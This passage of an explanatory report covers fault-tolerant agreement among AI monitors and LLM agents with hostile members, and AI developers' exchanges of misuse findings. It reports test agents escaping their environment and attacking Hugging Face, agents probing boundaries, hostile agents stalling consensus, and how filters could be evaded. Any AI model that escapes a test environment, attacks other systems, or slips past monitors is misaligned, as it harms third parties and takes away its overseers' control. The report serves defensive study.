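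The members repeat this for every sender. In the earlier example, the airport told two members "intrusion" and one "no intrusion", so all three now record its report as "intrusion". Each counts three reports, and they all disconnect the supplier. The airport's vote still decides the outcome, but the airport can no longer cause the members to make different decisions.

### Signatures, delays and cost

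Signatures make equivocation easier to expose. If nobody can forge or alter the hospital's signed reports, the bank can show the university a signed "intrusion", and the university can show the bank a signed "no intrusion". Both then know that the hospital lied, and they replace its report with a default they agreed on in advance. Lamport and colleagues prove that this method gives the honest members identical lists of reports, however many members lie. But if liars wrote most of those reports, they still win a majority vote.

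The method also needs deadlines, because members can notice a missing message only if the maximum delay is known and their clocks roughly agree. Internet connections sometimes fail for an unknown time before they recover. For such networks, *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) gives 3*f* + 1 members as the exact requirement, even with signatures.

The reason is that one of the four members may stay silent for good, so a group of three, called a *quorum*, must be enough to decide. Any two quorums share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and won't sign contradictory decisions. With only three members, a quorum would have to be two, and the liar could sign one decision with the hospital and the opposite one with the bank while those two couldn't reach each other.

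If there is no limit on delays, members can't tell a slow member from one that has crashed. No procedure can then guarantee both that it finishes and that the members agree exactly, even if only one member may fail. Procedures that make some random choices can still reach agreement with probability 1.

Agreement also takes time and many messages. To withstand *f* liars, members need *f* + 1 rounds, counting the first. In the last round of the method without signatures, they send

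(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) … (*n* − *f* − 1)

messages about each report. Adding the earlier rounds, a single report takes 9 messages among four members with one liar, 156 among seven with two, and 3,609 among ten with three. A coordinator would need one message from each member. Members can combine messages to reduce the number, and later protocols are much cheaper, but Lamport and colleagues cite a proof that some cases will always need *f* + 1 rounds.

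### Dropping the extremes and averaging the rest

When members exchange scores, it may be enough for their final numbers to be nearly equal. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, require that the honest members' final values be within a chosen distance of one another and lie between the lowest and highest values those members started with.

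In each round, every member sends its current value to all the others. It then drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest of the values it has, including its own. From the rest it takes the lowest and every *f*-th value after that, and averages them to get its new value. This resembles the trimmed mean in federated learning, but the members have to repeat it because a dishonest member can send each of them a different number.

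Suppose the hospital, the bank and the university start with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The airport always sends 0 to the hospital and 1 to the other two. In the first round, the hospital has 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, drops the first and last, and averages the middle two to get 0.4. The scores develop like this:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.691 |
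| Bank | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| University | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gap | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.009 |

The gap at least halves in every round if the group has more than three times as many members as liars. It shrinks faster in larger groups, by a factor of eight per round with ten members and one liar. Ten members with three liars could close the same initial gap in six rounds with 540 messages, compared with about 36,000 messages for exact agreement on all ten reports by the 1982 method. If message delays have no limit, approximate agreement is still possible, but Dolev and colleagues' method then needs more than five times as many members as liars.

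The airport has still raised the result to about 0.7, although the honest scores average 0.53. Nearly equal scores can also lead to different actions. If the members disconnect the supplier at 0.695 or above, the hospital will stay connected while the other two disconnect.

### Small models that had to settle on a number

Three experiments from 2026 tested groups of language-model agents, some of them hostile. In two, the agents had to agree on a whole number, and in the third they answered mathematics and commonsense questions, so none of the experiments tested detection.

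In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50. The group had to settle on any one of these numbers. In each round, every agent sent the others a number and a written justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement.

The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Without any hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. A short program could have solved this version in one round by having every agent send its number and then choose the lowest.

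Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones that used the larger model, running 25 games for each setting. Even one hostile agent made successful agreement much rarer. The honest agents rarely settled on a false value, but they usually ran out of time. The hostile agents' instructions recommended voting to continue. With one hostile agent, stopping the game took six of nine votes, so the eight honest agents could have stopped it on their own. With four, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop.

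These hostile agents could not equivocate, because each had to send everyone the same message. A group of nine also has more than twice the four members that the classical bound requires to tolerate one liar. But the experiment tested only one hostile strategy and two sizes of one model.

Larger models may do better, at least when no agent is hostile. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to agree on either 0 or 1 when each could talk only to its neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always succeeded, while Llama 4 Scout succeeded 67% of the time. Choosing between two values is also easier than choosing among as many as 16 starting numbers.

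The wording of the instructions also mattered, and a warning meant to make agents careful could stop them from agreeing. The larger Qwen model reached valid agreement in 75.4% of games without hostile agents when the prompt didn't mention such agents, and in 59.1% when it warned that there might be some. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a game that four mostly larger models could win only if all of them cooperated. When each agent could see messages from only two of the others and was told so, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the same restriction applied but the prompt mentioned neither it nor the number of players, all four cooperated in every round.

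### Removing extreme numbers before the model reads them

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether the classical method of dropping extreme values would help. The experiment used 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2, a very small model with 3 billion parameters, and varied the number of hostile agents. The agents again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, but each saw only the numbers from the previous round, without justifications. Some hostile agents pushed towards 0 and others towards 50.

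With 15 honest agents, the 3*f* + 1 bound allows up to seven hostile ones. The group often failed with far fewer. These are the success rates over ten games per setting, at three temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random):

| Temperature | No hostile agents | Two hostile | Four hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

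Allowing more rounds didn't help much. With six hostile agents, the group failed in every game, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. This is consistent with the classical theory, which proves only that a suitable procedure exists for such a group.

Anand and Pappas then used ordinary code to remove the highest and lowest numbers before each honest agent saw them. With four hostile agents, for example, the code removed four numbers from each end. The model still chose its own next number. The success rate rose to 100% in all but one of the settings with two or four hostile agents, and to 90% in that one. The code didn't need the exact number of hostile agents, because when it removed six numbers from each end, the group succeeded in every game with zero, two or four hostile agents.

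The filter worked even when there were more hostile agents than the bound allows, which shows how weak these attackers were. They didn't know about the filter and aimed for the ends of the range, where it removes numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by sending numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers. The proof that the gap halves applies to members who average the remaining values, but a language model may pick a different number.

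### Agents that score one another's answers

Answers to questions have no natural order as numbers do, so a filter needs another way to rank them. A method by Zheng and colleagues relies on the confidence that each agent reports in its own answer, but a hostile agent can claim to be certain. In the method from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead scores the answers it receives. The agent drops up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those it scores below its own, and then uses the rest to revise its answer.

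They tested both methods over six rounds with seven agents. Most groups had four strong models, two weak ones and one hostile agent that gave poor answers with full confidence. In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, there were four strong agents and three hostile ones. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy when every agent could communicate with every other:

| Questions and strong model | Before discussion | After, by claimed confidence | After, by own scoring |
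|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o mini | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| Commonsense, GPT-5 | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 67% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Own scoring was much safer, but in four of the five tests the strong agents still did slightly worse than before they talked. The weak agents generally improved, for example from 42% to 55% on MATH-500. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, all four honest agents had every answer right at the start, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time. That vote would have taken seven model calls per question, compared with 91 for six rounds of scoring and revising.

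Lee and colleagues also studied which agents should be able to communicate. If each agent may ignore up to *F* neighbours, the network should be (*F* + 1)-robust, meaning that of any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its group. That agent still receives something from outside after ignoring *F* neighbours, so the network can't split into groups that never hear from one another. On the MATH questions, a majority of the honest agents had the right answer 78–79% of the time in all three networks tested. All three were robust in this sense, so the comparison can't show how a network without this property would perform.

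The method also depends on agents recognising a good answer. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and keep its own mistake. Monitors would often find scoring harder than these agents did. A bank can check a mathematical solution, but it can't tell from a hospital's report alone whether the hospital's network had an intruder. The tests covered only groups of seven and nine agents, and one kind of hostile behaviour.

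### Running the protocol in code

In the number games, the models tried to reach agreement through their own judgement, and the small ones were bad at it. A company's monitors don't have to work this way. Each model can report its finding once, and an ordinary program can then sign it, exchange it and count the results. The 3*f* + 1 guarantee applies to such a program if it follows the protocol exactly, whatever model produced the finding. The program can only check whether findings match exactly, so the monitors would need to use a fixed format. Otherwise, it would count two differently worded descriptions of the same intrusion as a disagreement.

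Recording each model's finding before the exchange also prevents the models from changing their findings partway through. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that models may agree by coincidence in one round and disagree again later, so a group needs a rule for when an agreement is final.

Some designs let models revise their judgments while code controls the procedure. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) gives an example in which two models judge whether a patient has sepsis. They exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. A proof shows that the two can't get stuck waiting for each other, but not that each call to a model will finish.

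Language models may also help design the protocols. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) uses coding agents to search for new ones. Engineers can test the resulting code before they rely on it, which they can't do with a future conversation between agents.

### Agreeing on something false

Even a perfect agreement protocol can't ensure that a finding is true. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless value, and that their method only ensures that every computer uses the same one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a group of servers that receives a valid command to delete the only usable backup, which every server will delete even if the protocol works flawlessly.

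Honest monitors that make the same mistake will agree on it, possibly sooner than monitors that start out disagreeing. Zanolini's three invoice readers, for example, would all approve the forged invoice in the first round.

Dropping extreme values can also remove the only correct finding, as the trimmed mean did when only the bank had seen a new kind of break-in. In approximate agreement, even the bank would drop its own score.

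## AI developers that exchange findings about misuse

Companies that sell access to large AI models watch their customers for misuse, but each sees only the requests that reach its own models. Suppose a criminal wants to break into the hospital's network. He asks one company's model to list the hospital's staff, a second company's model to write a convincing e-mail from the payroll department, and a third's to repair a program that records passwords. Each request could have an innocent purpose, so no company has much reason to stop him. If one does close his account, he can take the same request to another.

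People who copy models can spread their activity in the same way. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which often costs much less than starting from scratch. A copier who needs three million answers could collect a million from each of three companies, too few to make any of them investigate. The companies could add up their counts under encryption, as banks can, but they would first have to work out which accounts belong to the same copier. If the copier uses a different name at each company, they would need to compare payment details or internet addresses, which are often personal data.

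### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

An early exchange for AI incidents began in October 2024, when MITRE (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, launched one after working with more than 15 companies. The largest developers made their own arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had agreed to share three kinds of information:

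- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules
- threats, such as who may be trying to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and how
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own

Sharing is voluntary and limited to serious risks to national security and public safety. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring or test their models.

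In February 2026, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies. It says the exchange has made its members' models safer, but it doesn't give the number of reports or an example of an attack that a shared finding stopped.

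The Forum doesn't say in these documents whether members may also share users' conversations or account details. Jailbreaks may be hard to separate from users' conversations, because a jailbreak is often a prompt that a user wrote.

### Sharing findings about copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service, especially by Chinese developers. The report, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied mostly on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

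At least two of the companies had already accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In February, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was still extracting results from US models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax. If each company relied on its own records, the accusations are two separate pieces of evidence against DeepSeek. But the companies had not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on copying.

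The companies argue that copied models often lack safeguards and could help people build weapons. They also have a commercial motive, since US officials reportedly estimate that copying costs the companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) reports that Chinese state media called the cooperation a sign of American anxiety about China's progress. The Forum's three categories don't explicitly include copying, although it could count as unauthorised access.

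### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, the chipmaker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that now lists more than 100 technology companies as members. In August, its members proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

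Members of SAFE would report any incident in which an AI system entered someone else's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it shouldn't. They would have to report it even if the agent had believed it was in a simulation, as Axios reported in *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The organisers modelled SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the proposal, promises independent governance in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings.

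Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would normally publish a preliminary account within 30 days and describe their repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers that their data may have leaked. These deadlines suit an exchange that studies causes, but they are too slow to stop an attack in progress. A report on a Friday incident might not reach SAFE until the following Thursday, whereas the attackers in Katti and colleagues' logs usually moved on within minutes.

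SAFE could also publish detection rules that members' software can read. A rule might flag any agent that tries several stolen passwords after being refused access. Each member could run the rule on its own logs without sharing any conversations, and count the false alarms before relying on it. But some failures may be hard to turn into rules. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who points out that agents often fail in ways that vary from one run to the next and leave no fixed signature.

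Krell nevertheless supports SAFE and expects near misses to be its most valuable reports. If an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, the public never hears of it, but other companies with similar agents could learn from the attempt. Near misses are also the easiest to withhold, because often only the company has noticed them.

After an incident, members would have to keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the identities and credentials involved. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares this evidence to an aircraft's flight recorder and wants security experts to have access to it. Neither Axios nor the Linux Foundation explains who would get access, or whether the company would first remove personal details.

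The proposal is open to AI developers, companies that use their models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, with government agencies as observers. This is a much broader group than the Forum's six companies. But Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not in the alliance in October 2026. It therefore lacked the two companies whose escaped agents had prompted much of the concern. Mark Weatherford of Nvidia said that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants, and that some companies or countries might not be welcome. He also conceded that a company may ask whether sharing is in its own interest. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

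### Checking what another company reports

A recipient can check some findings without trusting the sender. It can try a reported jailbreak on its own model, and if the jailbreak works, it doesn't matter who sent it or why. If the jailbreak fails, the sender may still be right, because the sender's model may have a weakness that the recipient's doesn't.

A warning about a person or firm is much harder to check. Suppose one company warns another that a biotechnology firm is trying to make a pathogen. The second company can search its own records for that firm, but finding nothing proves little, because the firm may have sent its suspicious requests only to the first company. If the second company believes a false warning, it may drop an honest customer, who may then move to the company that sent the warning. AI companies may also have too few confirmed cases of this kind to test one another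 as alert exchanges do.

An agent that breaks into another company's system can leave traces in both companies' logs, so the victim may be able to confirm or contradict the developer's report. A near miss may appear only in the developer's log, which the developer could alter before anyone else saw it.

A repeated warning can be mistaken for independent confirmation, as copied verdicts were on VirusTotal. If OpenAI warned the other members about a suspicious account and Google passed the warning on without naming its source, Meta might think that two companies had detected the account separately. In a confidential exchange, members may have to rely on the organisers to track where each report came from.

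Too many duplicate reports can also slow down the people who read them. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said the project's private list for security reports had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept finding the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was receiving about 70 security messages a month, up from nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

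The Forum's announcement, progress update and brief don't explain how members verify reports, recognise duplicates or deal with a member that reports falsely. Nor does the Linux Foundation's announcement of SAFE, although the evidence that SAFE members keep would at least give investigators something to examine. Business Standard reports in *AI jailbreak* that the Forum has also released a first common method for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

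### Competition law, liability and privacy

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. According to Bloomberg's sources, the companies were sharing little about distillation in April because they weren't sure what US antitrust guidance allowed. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans as more sensitive than such technical information.

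A jailbreak seems to be the kind of technical information the agencies had in mind. A warning about an abusive account is a less clear case, because it is also information about a customer. If a company reports that its next model can help design a virus, it may reveal what it is about to release. Mondaq warns that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle how far companies may coordinate on capabilities or release dates.

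Some people in the industry want an antitrust exemption or a safe harbour, which would protect companies that meet certain conditions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use it to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a plan.

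Other cooperation between the same companies has made the question more urgent. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies also plan to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. At the end of September, they and three other companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to meet regularly about safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that this agreement might ease antitrust concerns. The Center also mentions a lawsuit that accuses four developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. That accusation may make the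 companies more careful about what they tell one another, even though it isn't about sharing jailbreaks.

Companies may also keep quiet because a report could lead to a lawsuit or a fine. SAFE offers no safe harbour, but Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little resistance and that companies wanted to share. The Forum is more cautious, writing in its brief that information-sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

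The Forum mentions intellectual property protections and antitrust compliance in these documents, but not users' privacy. The Linux Foundation says only that SAFE would respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations. Neither explains when a company could lawfully send a user's prompts or identity to a competitor.

### A centre for secret intelligence

Governments have some of the information that AI companies need. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a foreign laboratory is stuck on one step in making a pathogen. An AI company may have a customer who keeps asking about that step, but the agency doesn't know about the customer, and without the agency's information the company can't tell him from an ordinary biologist.

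Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where the US government and AI companies would combine what they know. The government would provide classified intelligence to help companies design better tests and safeguards, and the companies would report suspicious behaviour after removing sensitive details. Hersman argues that existing bodies, including the Forum, don't have the legal authority, secure computers or security-cleared staff for this. She would prioritise chemical, biological and nuclear threats, because companies and governments already have ways to share information about cyberattacks but no established ones for biological misuse. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has also called for a federal centre to combine information about AI risks.

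Hersman's other reason is a dispute in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to take down its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access on 30 June, after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman believes both sides had to improvise because they had no shared facts and no routine way to work together. She wants the centre to have strong protections for civil liberties, and acknowledges that trust between the government and the companies is low.

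The same dispute may make companies reluctant to take part, since a company that reports a jailbreak could lose its own model. The Forum advises keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting, so that a company doesn't create new legal duties for itself by giving a warning. That separation would be hard to maintain in a centre the government helps run, because officials who learn of a dangerous flaw may feel obliged to act on it.
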